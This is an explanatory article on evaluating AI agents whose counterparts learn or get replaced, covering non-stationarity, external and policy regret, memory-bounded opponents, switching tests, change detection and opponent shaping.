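# Evaluating AI agents whose counterparts keep learning or being updated

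## Why a result depends on who the counterpart was, and when

An AI agent is a software system that chooses and carries out actions to reach a goal. Today it is usually built on a large language model. Many agents interact with other agents, for example by bargaining over prices, placing bids, playing on teams or dividing up a programming job, so how well they do depends partly on what the others do. A counterpart is any other agent, program or person whose behaviour affects the tested agent's result. Researchers often call a counterpart an "opponent", even when it is a partner with the same goal.

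Developers mostly judge agents whose counterparts change by snapshot evaluation. They freeze a set of counterparts at one point in time, let the agent play against them and report the average score. That score describes how the agent performs with those versions of those counterparts. It can become inaccurate when the counterparts learn or their makers replace them with newer versions, even if the agent itself hasn't changed.

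### One agent, two scores

A policy is an agent's rule for choosing actions from what it has seen. *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (Maisonhaute, Soulié and Michel, 2026) uses the textbook form, in which a policy gives each possible action a probability in every situation. If π is the tested agent's policy and σₜ stands for the policies of all its counterparts at time t, the agent's expected score is a function of both, J(π, σₜ).

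Most methods for training a single agent assume a stationary environment, in which the same action in the same situation has the same consequences, with the same probabilities, next month as today. Counterparts that change break this assumption. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, put the problem in one line, which in the notation above reads

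J(π, σₖ) ≠ J(π, σₖ₊₁),

where k counts the counterparts' updates. The policy π is identical on both sides. The name for this is non-stationarity: change over time in what an agent's actions lead to.

The prisoner's dilemma shows how large the effect can be. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect. With commonly used payoffs, each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect; a lone defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. Suppose the counterpart cooperates a quarter of the time, at random. Always defecting earns an average of 0.25 × 5 + 0.75 × 1 = 2 points a round, and always cooperating earns 0.75, so defecting is the right policy to learn. The counterpart then switches to tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and afterwards copies the other player's last move. Over the next 100 rounds, an agent that keeps defecting earns 5 points once and 1 point 99 times,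 an average of 1.04. Always cooperating would have earned 3 points a round. *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (Hernandez-Leal, Kaisers and colleagues, 2017) uses the same switch, without the numbers, to illustrate how a learned policy stops being optimal.

A best response to given counterparts is the policy that earns the most against them. An agent does best by defecting against the random player but cooperating with tit-for-tat, at least until the last round. A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies that are all best responses to one another, so no player gains by changing only its own. Hernandez-Leal and colleagues give two reasons to doubt that testing an agent against equilibrium play is enough: a game may have several equilibria, with no easy way to select one, and people in experiments usually do not play as the theory prescribes.

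The choice of counterpart affects a result even when no agent changes. Agents that train only with copies of themselves (self-play) settle on arbitrary habits that other agents don't share. *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues, 2026) reports scores from Overcooked V2, a cooperative cooking game. On one kitchen layout, agents from an older self-play training method averaged 154 points with their own training partners and −55 with agents from another run of the same method (cross-play, or play between different agents).

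Coding agents have nearly removed that gap on the same layout. A language model writes the policy as a program, tries it out in self-play and revises it. Programs from separate runs of GPT-6 Astra scored 138 in self-play and 137 in cross-play. A gap remains on a layout where the cooks must settle on a convention while they play. There, GPT-6 Astra fell from 214 in self-play to 177 in cross-play, and Claude Opus 5 fell from 209 to 120. Preliminary evidence suggests that unfamiliar partners also do less harm than before in the card game Hanabi. In *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (2026), teams that mixed one copy of Grok 3 Mini with copies of o4-mini scored between the two models' self-play scores of 14.9 and 11.3. An unfamiliar partner therefore no longer routinely ruins cooperation, but Grok 3 Mini's result still depended on its teammates.

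### Adaptation and version replacement

Adaptation is change in a counterpart's behaviour during an interaction. It can come from training, which alters a model's weights, or from the counterpart's use of its history. Language models can adapt without any change to their weights by adjusting to the history in their input, which is called in-context learning. Version replacement means swapping one model version for another between interactions. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, treat replacement as a selection pressure because developers and users discard and replace models based on how they perform after release.

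An evaluator can undo some changes in a counterpart more easily than others. If the counterpart has adapted in context, she can clear its memory to restore the original and rerun the match from the first move. She can get back a version that has been replaced only if its maker still offers it. Tit-for-tat is the limiting case of adapting in context. It responds to the agent's moves in every round, but Hernandez-Leal and colleagues class it as stationary because its rule never changes.

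Replacing a counterpart can also change its behavior abruptly. The 2017 survey distinguishes opponents that do not adapt, opponents that adapt slowly (with a limit on how much their policy changes from one round to the next), and opponents that may switch to any policy. A new model version can differ from the previous one by any amount, so an agent that copes well with gradual drift may still fail on the day a new version is released.

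### Change that the agent provokes

Some of this change would have come anyway. Some of it is a response to the tested agent, and for that Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026), in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, use the term endogenous non-stationarity. A learning problem has this property when deploying a policy π changes either the transition dynamics P, meaning the chances of each next state s′ after action a in state s, or the reward R, because other agents respond to π. In symbols:

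P_π(s′ | s, a) ≠ P(s′ | s, a) or R_π(s, a) ≠ R(s, a).

Exogenous non-stationarity has causes outside the agent, such as the seasons. Both adaptation and replacement can be either exogenous or caused by the agent, as some invented cases involving a purchasing agent show.

| | The agent provoked it | It would have come anyway |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptation during an interaction | A seller's bot notices that the agent always accepts the third offer, and holds out for it | The bot raises its price in mid-negotiation because another buyer has just paid more |
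| Version replacement between interactions | The seller retrains its bot on records of the deals it lost to the agent | The seller's supplier retires the old model on a fixed schedule |

To tell which column applies when the agent's score falls, the evaluator needs a comparison group of counterparts of the same make that never met the agent. If they have changed just as much, the agent did not cause the change. Policy regret, a measure with its own mathematical theory, is based on a similar question about how the counterpart would have behaved if the agent had played differently.

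Trivedi and colleagues also make the bolder claim that optimising against counterparts' past behaviour can be self-defeating. When developers train a policy to exploit some habit of its counterparts more heavily, its deployed score changes by the gain it would make if they kept behaving as before, plus the effect of their reactions. If those reactions hurt the agent by more than that gain, its score falls in deployment while rising in training.

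The argument is valid, but it depends heavily on the assumption that the counterpart's reactions hurt the agent. That is plausible when the counterpart is a seller who learns a buyer's weakness, but much less plausible when it is a partner in a shared kitchen, whose adaptation may be what the agent needs.

### A worked example

Version replacement can move a score a long way without any adaptation. Suppose an agent wins 70% of its matches against version 1 of a counterpart and 40% against version 2, and neither version learns. If s is the share of counterparts that run version 2, the agent's expected win rate is

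0.70 × (1 − s) + 0.40 × s = 0.70 − 0.30s.

At the time of the test, s is 10% and the agent wins 67% of the time. As users upgrade, s rises to 60% and the same agent's win rate falls to 52%. The 67% result was correct for the pool in the month of the test.

More matches would not have helped. With 1,000 matches, the usual 95% margin around 67% is about 3 points, but that margin covers only chance variation in sampling from the same pool. Rankings can also change with the pool. A second agent that wins 60% against either version looks worse than the first at the time of the test, but better once version 2's share passes one third.

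An agent can also improve and still score lower than before. If the developers improve the first agent by 5 points against both versions, it wins 57% at a 60% share, ten points below the old agent's published figure. *Evolving in the Agent Jungle via History-Informed Opponent Awareness* (2026) warns that when language-model agents revise their own strategies, a sound revision may look useless because the opponents improved in the meantime. It also describes the opposite mistake, in which a revision tested only against the latest opponents may look good because it exploits a temporary weakness, and then do badly against strategies from earlier rounds.

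An evaluator who records an agent's results separately against versions 1 and 2 of a counterpart can recompute the average for any mix of the two, but has no results for version 3. Tables of such results are also used to build meta-games, in which players choose between whole agents instead of single moves.

### How learning agents deal with changing opponents

Researchers worked on this problem long before language models. Hernandez-Leal and colleagues sorted the algorithms of their day into five classes, in rising order of sophistication:

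- Ignore the change. Fictitious play, a method from 1951, counts the opponent's past moves and assumes the same frequencies will continue.
- Forget. The agent keeps learning and lets recent observations displace old ones.
- Respond to target opponents. The designer decides in advance which strategies to expect, say tit-for-tat and two others, and prepares the agent for those. A strategy missing from the list leaves it with a poor policy.
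- Learn a model of the opponent. The agent infers the current strategy, watches for a switch and, in some versions, reuses an old model when an old strategy returns. It does not allow for an opponent that reasons about the agent.
- Use theory of mind. The agent assumes that the opponent is modelling it in turn, and works out a best response to that opponent's best response.

Most of the algorithms are no longer in use, but the scheme still explains why a snapshot evaluation can mislead. Against fixed counterparts, an agent that ignores change may do as well as one that anticipates it. *NestRL* (Biswas, Kalwar and colleagues, 2026) gives a clear example. In its version of a foraging game, two agents must stand beside the same piece of food and lift it together. Five trained agents all succeeded in 93% to 95% of episodes with partners that followed a fixed rule. With unfamiliar partners that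 adapted, four of them succeeded in only 38% to 58%. The fifth, trained with adaptive partners in the spirit of the theory-of-mind class, still succeeded in 86%, although its score with fixed partners had not set it apart.

### Tests in isolation

In a February 2025 report published by the Cooperative AI Foundation, Hammond and colleagues complain that today's AI systems are "developed and tested in isolation" although they will soon interact. They call for tests against diverse co-players, and object that many theoretical results about learning assume the other agents learn in much the same way. They also criticize model cards, the standard fact sheets for AI models, for describing a single system that its makers froze before release. For agents that keep learning, they point to "reward reports", which document how a system adapts after deployment.

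*SocialGym* (He, Zhou and Sap, 2026) ran ten language models through 22 social games. Because a model's score depends on whom it plays, the study had every model play every role against the other nine. Some earlier benchmarks had matched every model against a single reference opponent, GPT-4 in one case and GPT-3.5 in another, which tied their scores to models that soon became outdated.

Even a wider pool captures counterparts at only one point in time. Trivedi and colleagues call an evaluation static if its test conditions do not depend on the policy under test, however many tasks it includes, and dynamic if counterparts update in response to that policy. They know of no existing method that meets all their requirements for a dynamic evaluation. The designer has to choose how the counterparts learn, how deeply they model the agent and which equilibrium the score is meant to reflect, and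 must keep scores comparable between runs. Each choice is open to dispute, and a dynamic score holds only for the learning rule the designer chose.

### What a result has to state

Readers can still interpret a plain snapshot if they are told which counterparts the agent met, when it met them, and whether those counterparts could learn. They need the versions and the share of each, not just "other language models", because they can't redo the sum in the worked example without the shares. The date matters because a product can keep its name while the model behind it changes, and because the mix of versions in use keeps changing.

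Evaluators may be most tempted to leave out whether the counterparts could learn, but this can change the result substantially. Biswas and colleagues also tested an agent built on GPT-6.1 in a cooking game where two players must agree on a recipe without talking. The agent succeeded every time with fixed partners, even when each partner could cook only some of the recipes and gave no sign of which. With adaptive partners who could cook everything, it succeeded in 89% of episodes, which was not significantly different statistically from its result with fixed partners. With adaptive partners who had the hidden limits, it succeeded in only 33%. That figure also depends on how long the partners stayed together, since success rose from 16% in the first episode with a partner to 46% in the fifth.

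An adequate report for the worked example would be that the agent won 67% of 1,000 matches in the first week of March against a pool of 90% version 1 and 10% version 2, with no training between matches and every counterpart's memory cleared before each one.

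## What can be proved about playing against a counterpart that reacts

The agent that kept defecting against tit-for-tat earned 104 points in 100 rounds, while steady cooperation would have earned 300. Whether a test counts this as a failure depends on how it measures regret, the gap between what an agent earned and what some alternative would have earned. The two common measures of regret agree when the counterpart ignores the agent, but can lead to opposite conclusions when it reacts.

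### External regret and policy regret

Suppose an agent takes the actions a₁, a₂, …, a_T over T rounds. Its payoff in round t may depend on everything it has done so far, because the counterpart may have reacted to it, so write the payoff as uₜ(a₁, …, aₜ). External regret is the shortfall from the best fixed action, assuming the counterpart would have made the same moves:

R(T) = maxₐ Σₜ [uₜ(a₁, …, aₜ₋₁, a) − uₜ(a₁, …, aₜ)].

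Policy regret counts how the counterpart would have reacted if the agent had taken the fixed action from the start:

P(T) = maxₐ Σₜ [uₜ(a, …, a) − uₜ(a₁, …, aₜ)].

The two measures differ only in the history used in the first term. A fixed action is the simplest policy, and some later work compares the agent with more complex ones. If the agent chooses at random, both measures use expected payoffs.

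Over 100 rounds against tit-for-tat, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the two measures rank the simplest agents in opposite orders:

| The agent's play | Points | External regret | Policy regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 104 | 0 | 196 |
| Always cooperate | 300 | 200 | 0 |

Against the defector, tit-for-tat cooperated once and then defected 99 times. Always defecting against that fixed list of moves earns 104 points and always cooperating earns 3, so the defector's external regret is zero. Against the cooperator, tit-for-tat cooperated all 100 times. Always defecting against those moves would have earned 500 points, but no agent could have earned that in actual play, because tit-for-tat would have stopped cooperating after the first defection.

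Poland and Hutter (2005), in *Defensive Universal Learning with Experts*, used the same game to warn against using standard learning algorithms when a learner's decisions influence its environment. Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues (2026) show in *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* that any player whose external regret per round shrinks to zero in the repeated prisoner's dilemma must end up defecting almost all the time. Developers who select agents for low external regret in this game are therefore selecting for defection.

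Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, defined policy regret to address a flaw in external regret. External regret compares the agent's score with what it would have scored by playing other moves while the counterpart still reacted to its actual ones, which they point out is impossible. An agent can also have low external regret by making the alternatives as bad as its own choice. If some action always provokes the counterpart into making every action worthless in the next round, an agent that repeats it has almost no external regret, because after the first round no other action would have scored better.

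### Why no algorithm is safe against every counterpart

Learning theorists ask whether an algorithm's regret is sublinear, meaning that regret per round shrinks towards zero as the game gets longer. Many algorithms achieve sublinear external regret, even for a bandit player, who sees only the payoff of the action it took. But Arora, Dekel and Tewari proved that no bandit algorithm can guarantee sublinear policy regret against every adaptive counterpart.

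The proof uses a counterpart that remembers only the agent's opening action. Any algorithm opens with some action y with a probability p above zero. From round 2 on, every action pays 0 if the agent opened with y and 1 if it opened with anything else. The agent then expects to lose p points a round for the rest of the game, compared with a fixed action other than y. If there are four possible openings, the counterpart can pick one that the agent chooses at least a quarter of the time, so the expected loss is at least a quarter of a point a round however long they play. External regret is zero throughout, because all actions pay the same within any one round.

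The agent cannot recover by learning, because by the time it has evidence of its mistake it can no longer undo it. A counterpart can also harm the agent by predicting its choices. One such counterpart copies the calculations of EXP3, a standard bandit algorithm, and sets the loss for each action equal to the probability that EXP3 will choose it. EXP3 drifts towards choosing at random and keeps incurring losses, while always playing any one action would have lost little.

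Both counterparts are built to defeat a particular algorithm, so the theorem does not show that ordinary counterparts are this unforgiving. A negative result does not require a hostile counterpart, though. *On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies* (Loftin and Oliehoek, 2022) gives one for partners, using a regret that also compares the agent with strategies it could have followed from the start of the game.

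### Holding an action for a block of rounds

More can be proved if the counterpart forgets the agent's earlier actions. A counterpart is m-memory-bounded if the agent's payoff depends only on its current action and the m actions before it. Tit-for-tat has m = 1, as does a fee for switching actions.

For such counterparts, Arora, Dekel and Tewari convert an ordinary bandit algorithm into one with sublinear policy regret. They divide the T rounds into blocks of τ rounds, with τ larger than m. At the start of each block, the algorithm picks one action, which the agent plays for the whole block. The algorithm then receives only the average payoff over the block and treats the block as one round.

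This works because the counterpart remembers only the last m rounds. During the first m rounds of a block, it may still be reacting to the previous action. After that, it remembers only the current action, so it reacts as if the agent had played that action since the start of the game. In those later rounds, the payoffs in the formulas for external regret and policy regret are equal. They can differ only in the first m rounds of each block, and by at most one point per round, because payoffs are between 0 and 1.

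There are about T/τ blocks. If the original algorithm has external regret of at most R(J) over J rounds, the policy regret of the new one is at most

τ·R(T/τ) + m·T/τ + τ.

The first term is the algorithm's own regret, scaled up because every choice now lasts τ rounds. The second is the regret from the unsettled rounds, and the last covers an unfinished block at the end. Longer blocks reduce the second term but leave the algorithm fewer chances to learn. If R(J) grows like J^q, the best block length is of order T^((1−q)/(2−q)), and policy regret then grows like T^(1/(2−q)). A k-armed bandit, the standard problem of choosing repeatedly among k actions, has q = 1/2. Blocks of order T^(1/3) therefore give policy regret of order T^(2/3).

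That guarantee is weak in short games. For EXP3, the leading term of the bound is (m + 1)(7k log k)^(1/3)·T^(2/3). With two actions and a memory of one round, this is about 427 over 1,000 rounds, or 0.43 a round. On the prisoner's dilemma's scale of 0 to 5 points, that allows a loss of 2.1 points a round. Always defecting against tit-for-tat is the failure the theorem is meant to address, but it loses only about 2 points a round, so the theorem doesn't rule it out over 1,000 rounds. Over a million rounds, the allowed loss falls to about 0.2 points a round.

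The 2012 paper left open whether another method could do better. *Online Learning with Switching Costs and Other Adaptive Adversaries* (Cesa-Bianchi, Dekel and Shamir, 2013) proved lower bounds of order T^(2/3) for counterparts with very short memories. *Bandits with Switching Costs* (Dekel, Ding and colleagues, 2013) then showed that, apart from logarithmic factors, T^(2/3) is the best that any bandit algorithm can guarantee against memory-bounded counterparts.

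### When the two measures conflict

Arora, Dinitz and colleagues (2018) proved in *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* that in some games an agent cannot keep both kinds of regret low. In each round of a game like the one in their proof, the agent can honour a deal or break it. If it honoured the last two deals, it earns ½ for honouring this one and 1 for breaking it. Otherwise it earns nothing that round, whatever it does.

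Over 300 rounds, ignoring the start, an agent that always honours its deals earns 150 points. It has no policy regret, but its external regret is 150, because breaking the deal would have earned another half point in every round. An agent that breaks every third deal earns 100 points. Its external regret is zero and its policy regret is 50. In this game, any strategy that keeps one kind of regret sublinear makes the other grow linearly with the number of rounds.

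The conflict disappears when both players learn by certain common methods. The 2018 paper calls an algorithm stable if changing the other player's last m moves barely changes what it does next. EXP3 is stable, and so is multiplicative weights, which gradually shifts probability towards actions that have done well. If both players, such as two sellers setting prices, use stable algorithms with sublinear external regret, both also have sublinear policy regret. This happens because each player reacts so slowly that its moves would have been nearly the same if the other's last few moves had been different.

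That theorem offers only limited reassurance, because its benchmark replaces just the agent's last m moves with the fixed action and leaves the earlier history unchanged. The benchmark therefore omits anything a slow learner would have learned if the agent had treated it differently for hundreds of rounds. Liu and colleagues object that the assumption limits how far opponents can adapt, and that the benchmark, being a fixed action, cannot respond to anything.

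Their own measure, repeated policy regret, compares the agent with whole strategies that react to the history and may change over time, as in dynamic regret. Two tit-for-tat players do well by this measure. With the payoffs used here, either player could improve only by defecting in the last round, which would gain 2 points however long the game is.

Proving a guarantee against a stronger benchmark requires stronger conditions. If the comparison strategy can change freely, it could happen to guess every coin toss correctly, and no real player can keep up with that. Liu and colleagues prove that the comparison strategy must change slowly for a guarantee to be possible, and that neither it nor the opponents can have perfect recall.

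### Games in which the situation changes

Most tasks are not the same small game repeated. In a Markov game, both players' actions also determine the next situation, or state. Play runs in episodes of a fixed number of steps, and policy regret compares whole policies over many episodes.

Nguyen-Tang and Arora (2024), in *Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries*, show that bounding the counterpart's memory does not guarantee efficient learning in Markov games. If the counterpart's rule for responding can change from episode to episode, the number of episodes needed to learn can grow exponentially with the size of the game. Even with a fixed rule and a memory of one episode, regret can grow in proportion to the number of episodes until the agent has played about as many episodes as it has policies. This is because the counterpart may respond to two nearly identical policies in unrelated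 ways, so trying one reveals nothing about the other. A game with 2 actions, 10 states and 5 steps has 2⁵⁰ deterministic policies, about a million billion.

Regret of order √T is possible if the counterpart is consistent, meaning that whenever two of the agent's policies do the same thing in some state at some step, the counterpart responds to both in the same way there. This is better than the T^(2/3) limit for bandits because the response rule stays fixed, so the agent can discard a bad policy for good and rarely needs to switch. One argument for this assumption is that a self-interested opponent has reason to be consistent. That is plausible for an opponent that works out a best response, but less so for a language model, whose answer may change with an irrelevant change of wording.

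Arora (2026), in *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games*, also obtains policy regret of order √T when the agent cannot see the state directly. The proof assumes that the response rule is fixed and varies smoothly with the agent's policy, that observations reveal enough about the hidden state, and that the true model is among those the agent considers. The algorithm picks a policy, plays it for m − 1 episodes and discards those results. It then collects data under the same policy until it reaches a preset limit or the data contradict the model used to choose the policy. The guarantee covers only how much data the agent needs, and computing the policy may be infeasible in large games.

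The same paper covers memories that fade instead of ending abruptly. The counterpart's internal state z follows

zₜ = γzₜ₋₁ + (1 − γ)φ(πₜ),

where φ(πₜ) is a numerical description of the agent's policy in episode t, and γ, between 0 and 1, is the share of the old state that survives each episode. The warm-up has to last about log(2T)/(1 − γ) episodes. For 10,000 episodes this means about 100 if γ is 0.9, and about 990 if γ is 0.99.

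### What a log can and cannot show

An evaluator who has a log of past play and the payoff table can compute external regret but not, in general, policy regret. In the always-defecting agent's log, the counterpart cooperates once and then defects 99 times. Tit-for-tat would produce that log, and so would a program that cooperates once and then defects regardless of what the agent does. Policy regret is 196 against tit-for-tat but zero against the other program, where defecting was the best fixed action. A longer log of the same agent would not help the evaluator tell the two counterparts apart.

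Nguyen-Tang and Arora consider a setting in which the opponent reveals, after each episode, the policy it used. This information is enough for low external regret, but it gives no general advantage for policy regret, because the revealed policy was a response to the agent's actual play, not to the alternative play it is being compared with.

An evaluator can restore a copy of the counterpart to its starting condition, let a different agent play it from the first move, and compare the two agents' totals. Apart from sampling error, the difference is a lower bound on policy regret, since some policy she did not try may do better still. If she knows the counterpart's rule completely, as with tit-for-tat, she can calculate policy regret without playing.

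Sometimes she cannot restore the counterpart, and has to send two agents in turn to the same running copy. The block argument then becomes a rule of test design. Suppose a cooperating agent and a defecting agent take turns against one tit-for-tat player, each staying for a block of τ rounds. Each agent's first round is a reaction to the other's last move. Once the alternation is under way, the average points per round are:

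| Rounds per turn | Cooperating agent | Defecting agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | 5.00 |
| 3 | 2.00 | 2.33 |
| 4 | 2.25 | 2.00 |
| 10 | 2.70 | 1.40 |
| 100 | 2.97 | 1.04 |

When turns last three rounds or fewer, the test ranks the agents in the wrong order for anyone who will use one of them for long. Dropping the first round of each turn gives 3 points against 1, provided turns last at least two rounds. A counterpart with a longer memory needs a longer warm-up. An evaluator who does not know how long can plot the score against the number of rounds since the switch and look for where it levels off, although a slower reaction may still be under way at that point. Discarding the early rounds is wrong if users will meet each counterpart only briefly, because those are the only rounds they will get.

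### Counterparts that keep notes

How far these results apply to language-model agents depends on whether the agents forget. If the evaluator clears an agent's history after every match, the agent carries nothing into the next. A limit on input length restricts how much an agent can read at once, but an agent that keeps notes can still preserve an old event by copying it into each new set of notes, even if the notes are limited in size.

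A counterpart can do something similar without any notes. Suppose it cooperates if both players cooperated in the last round, and otherwise defects. It looks back only one round, yet a single defection by the agent makes it defect forever, because each of its own defections triggers the next. The agent's payoff therefore still depends on a move made long ago, so the counterpart is not memory-bounded in the 2012 sense. Liu and colleagues use this mechanism in a more elaborate game to prove that policy regret can grow in proportion to the length of play even when the opponent looks back only a few rounds.

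They therefore replace the fixed window with a memory that decays. For some γ below 1, if two histories end in the same L rounds, the probability of any action after one must be at least 1 − γ^(L+1) times its probability after the other. Taken literally, this excludes tit-for-tat, whose next move depends entirely on the last round. One of their algorithms works under a looser condition, provided that the opponent's strategy also changes slowly. The opponent may respond to a fixed window of recent rounds, as long as every action keeps a small probability regardless of history. This allows a tit-for-tat player that sometimes makes mistakes. Random errors eventually garble a message carried in moves, but not one kept in a written note.

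An evaluator can check the decay condition by giving two copies of a counterpart the same last ten rounds, with notes that record different earlier dealings, and comparing their next moves. Suppose the copy with a clean record accepts an offer 60% of the time and the copy whose notes mention a broken deal accepts it 10% of the time. The condition then holds only if γ is at least 0.98. One of the efficient methods Liu and colleagues propose requires γ to be at most 1/8 in a two-player game, so its guarantee would not cover this counterpart.

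It is reasonable to assume that a counterpart has bounded memory if the evaluator erases its history and notes on a known schedule, but doubtful if the counterpart keeps its own records of whom it has dealt with. Erasing the notes before each match makes a test repeatable, but the score then measures play against counterparts that start with no record of the agent. If the deployed versions keep their notes, an early mistake may harm the agent's results far more than it did in the test.

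## Experiments in which the counterpart changes during the interaction

In some experiments, a scripted counterpart switches strategies partway through a game. In others, the counterpart learns as the game goes on, which is closer to real use but makes it harder to tell what caused a result.

### Switching a scripted counterpart

In a switching test, the counterpart changes strategy in a round that the experimenter chooses and does not reveal to the agent. The change happens in that round whatever the agent does, so the agent cannot have caused it. A second game without the switch shows what the agent would have earned otherwise.

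Suppose an agent earns 3 points a round, drops to 1 point for 12 rounds after its counterpart switches, and then returns to 3. Over 100 rounds it averages (88 × 3 + 12 × 1) / 100 = 2.76 points, which looks like a minor loss. If the counterpart switched every 20 rounds and the agent took 12 rounds to recover each time, the average would be 1.8.

Run and Ding (2026), in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity*, review how to test agents that adapt in context. They warn that an average over the whole game can hide the rounds in which adaptation matters most. Several of their measures suit a switching test:

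- Recovery time is the number of rounds after the switch until the agent again earns close to the best available score. In the example it is 12.
- Dynamic regret is the total shortfall from whatever policy is best at each moment. If 3 points a round is the best available score both before and after the switch, dynamic regret is 12 × (3 − 1) = 24.
- Sensitivity to outdated context is the score the agent loses because its input still contains history from before the switch.

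To measure sensitivity to outdated context, the evaluator runs two copies of the agent after the switch. One sees only the rounds since the switch, and the other sees the earlier rounds as well. If J is the average score, the sensitivity is

S = J(recent history) − J(recent and outdated history).

If the copies earn 2.9 and 2.5 points a round, the old history costs the agent 0.4 points a round.

An agent that earns 3 points a round for 50 rounds and 2.52 for the next 50 also averages 2.76 with a dynamic regret of 24, but it never recovers. While the best available score stays the same, dynamic regret adds no information to the average, and only recovery time distinguishes these two agents. Dynamic regret is more useful when the best available score changes. If the counterpart switches from tit-for-tat to always defecting, no policy can earn more than 1 point a round from then on, so an agent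 whose score falls from 3 points to 1 has almost no dynamic regret.

A test in which the counterpart switches strategy only once favours agents that forget quickly. An agent that discards its history at the first sign of change may recover fast, but it has to start again if the old strategy returns. Run and Ding therefore recommend bringing back an earlier strategy and timing the recovery again. They also suggest telling one copy of the agent the counterpart's current strategy. If that copy does well and the ordinary one does badly, the agent can play well against the new strategy but failed to identify it.

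Their survey leaves out change caused by other learning agents. The measures still work when the counterpart switches according to a script, because the script fixes the best available score in advance. If the counterpart learns, that score depends on how the agent has acted toward it so far. This dependence led theorists to develop policy regret, and it is a problem for dynamic regret too.

In *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models*, Singh, Radhakrishna and Gulwani (2025) switched the opponent from one classical strategy to another in the middle of a repeated prisoner's dilemma game, and compared language models with ten human participants. The best model took an average of 3.7 rounds to recover, and the people took 5.4.

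These figures deserve little weight. According to the paper's introduction, the models adapt more slowly than people, which contradicts the abstract and the results table. The model's score is also inconsistent with its cooperation rate. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a player who cooperates in 66.8% of rounds can average at most 0.668 × 3 + 0.332 × 5 = 3.66 points, but the model's score in the table is 4.01. The two figures can both be right only if they cover different rounds.

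In this experiment, Singh and colleagues plot recovery as a return to the earlier rate of cooperation. By that measure, if the counterpart has switched to always defecting, an agent that goes back to cooperating would count as recovered even though it would earn nothing.

### Noticing a switch

An agent may see no sign that its counterpart has changed. If the agent always defects and its counterpart switches from always defecting to tit-for-tat, both players go on defecting. Steady cooperation would now earn the agent nearly 3 points a round, but it can only discover this by trying a cooperative move.

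Other switches change the score, and a program can monitor the score for them. *Online Learning for Uninformed Markov Games* (2026) adds a change detector to a learning algorithm because an opponent who seldom switches leaves the agent in a nearly stationary environment between switches. Saberi Khomami and Vassileva (2026), in *Online Change-point Detection for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, measured how well a detector works when the score is its only input.

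In one experiment, two agents trained on a shared task. A speaker saw the colour of the goal and sent a message to a listener, which saw the landmarks and had to move to the right one. Halfway through the 40,000 training episodes, the experimenters changed the task. In some runs they gave the landmarks new colours, and in others they began to reward reaching the landmark farthest from the original goal. This is only indirect evidence about changing counterparts, because the experimenters changed the task and not an agent's policy, although the agents then had to work out a new convention with each other.

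The detector first averages the last eight episode scores, giving R̄ₑ after episode e. It then tracks how abruptly that average moves:

Vₑ = β(R̄ₑ − R̄ₑ₋₁)² + (1 − β)Vₑ₋₁, with β = 2/3.

Finally, a standard statistical test compares the ten latest values of V with earlier ones and raises an alarm if their distributions differ too much. Saberi Khomami and Vassileva compared this detector with two simpler versions, using three runs for each kind of change.

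| Detector | Change | Episodes until the first alarm after the change | Alarms before the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full version | Reward rule | 251 | 10.7 |
| Full version | Colours | 262 | 8.3 |
| Averaging and test only | Reward rule | 104 | 298.3 |
| Averaging and test only | Colours | 52 | 300.3 |
| Test on raw scores | Reward rule | 18,424, in one run of three | 0 |
| Test on raw scores | Colours | 4,178, in one run of three | 0.3 |

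The version without the variance step had the shortest delay, but only because it raised alarms so often. It raised about 300 false alarms in the first 20,000 episodes, or one every 67, so it would probably have raised an alarm within a hundred episodes or so even if nothing had changed. The full version raised a false alarm only about once every 2,000 episodes, so its delay of about 250 episodes is good evidence that it responded to the change.

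The detector is also sensitive to its settings. When the experimenters averaged ten scores instead of eight, the delay in detecting the colour change rose from 262 episodes to 1,100, and with β = 1 the detector missed the change in all three runs. They compared these settings on the same three runs that produced the main colour-change result, so the delay could be longer in a new task. Even a delay of 250 episodes is too long for an agent that negotiates only once with each counterpart.

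### Opponent shaping

Some agents deliberately steer counterparts that learn. Opponent shaping means choosing actions for their effect on what a counterpart learns.

The usual target in these experiments is a naive learner, which treats the other player's policy as fixed and adjusts its own in whatever direction would raise its score. Let θ stand for the parameters of the agent's policy and φ for those of the counterpart's. Let V(θ, φ) be the agent's expected score and W(θ, φ) the counterpart's. A naive counterpart with learning rate α takes the step

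φ′ = φ + α∇_φ W(θ, φ),

where ∇_φ W is the direction in which changing φ raises W fastest.

Foerster and colleagues introduced the first well-known shaping method, Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness (LOLA), in 2018. An ordinary learner follows the gradient of V(θ, φ). A LOLA agent follows the gradient of its score after the counterpart's next step:

∇_θ V(θ, φ + α∇_φ W(θ, φ)).

Here θ affects the score twice, once directly and once through what the counterpart is about to learn.

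A simplified prisoner's dilemma shows the difference. Suppose the counterpart cooperates with probability y in every round. The agent answers a cooperative move with cooperation with probability p, and otherwise defects. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the long-run scores per round are

V = 1 + 4y − py − py² for the agent, and
W = 1 − y + 4py − py² for the counterpart.

At p = y = 0.5, the slope of V in p is −0.75, so an ordinary learner learns to return cooperation less often. The counterpart's incentive to cooperate is the slope of W in y, 4p − 1 − 2py, which rises with p. If the counterpart's learning rate α is 0.2, the slope that a LOLA agent follows is +0.78, and the agent learns to return cooperation more often. If α is 0.05, that slope is −0.35, and the LOLA agent moves in the same direction as the ordinary learner. The sign changes at an α of about 0.1, so whether reciprocity benefits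 the agent over one step depends on how fast the counterpart learns.

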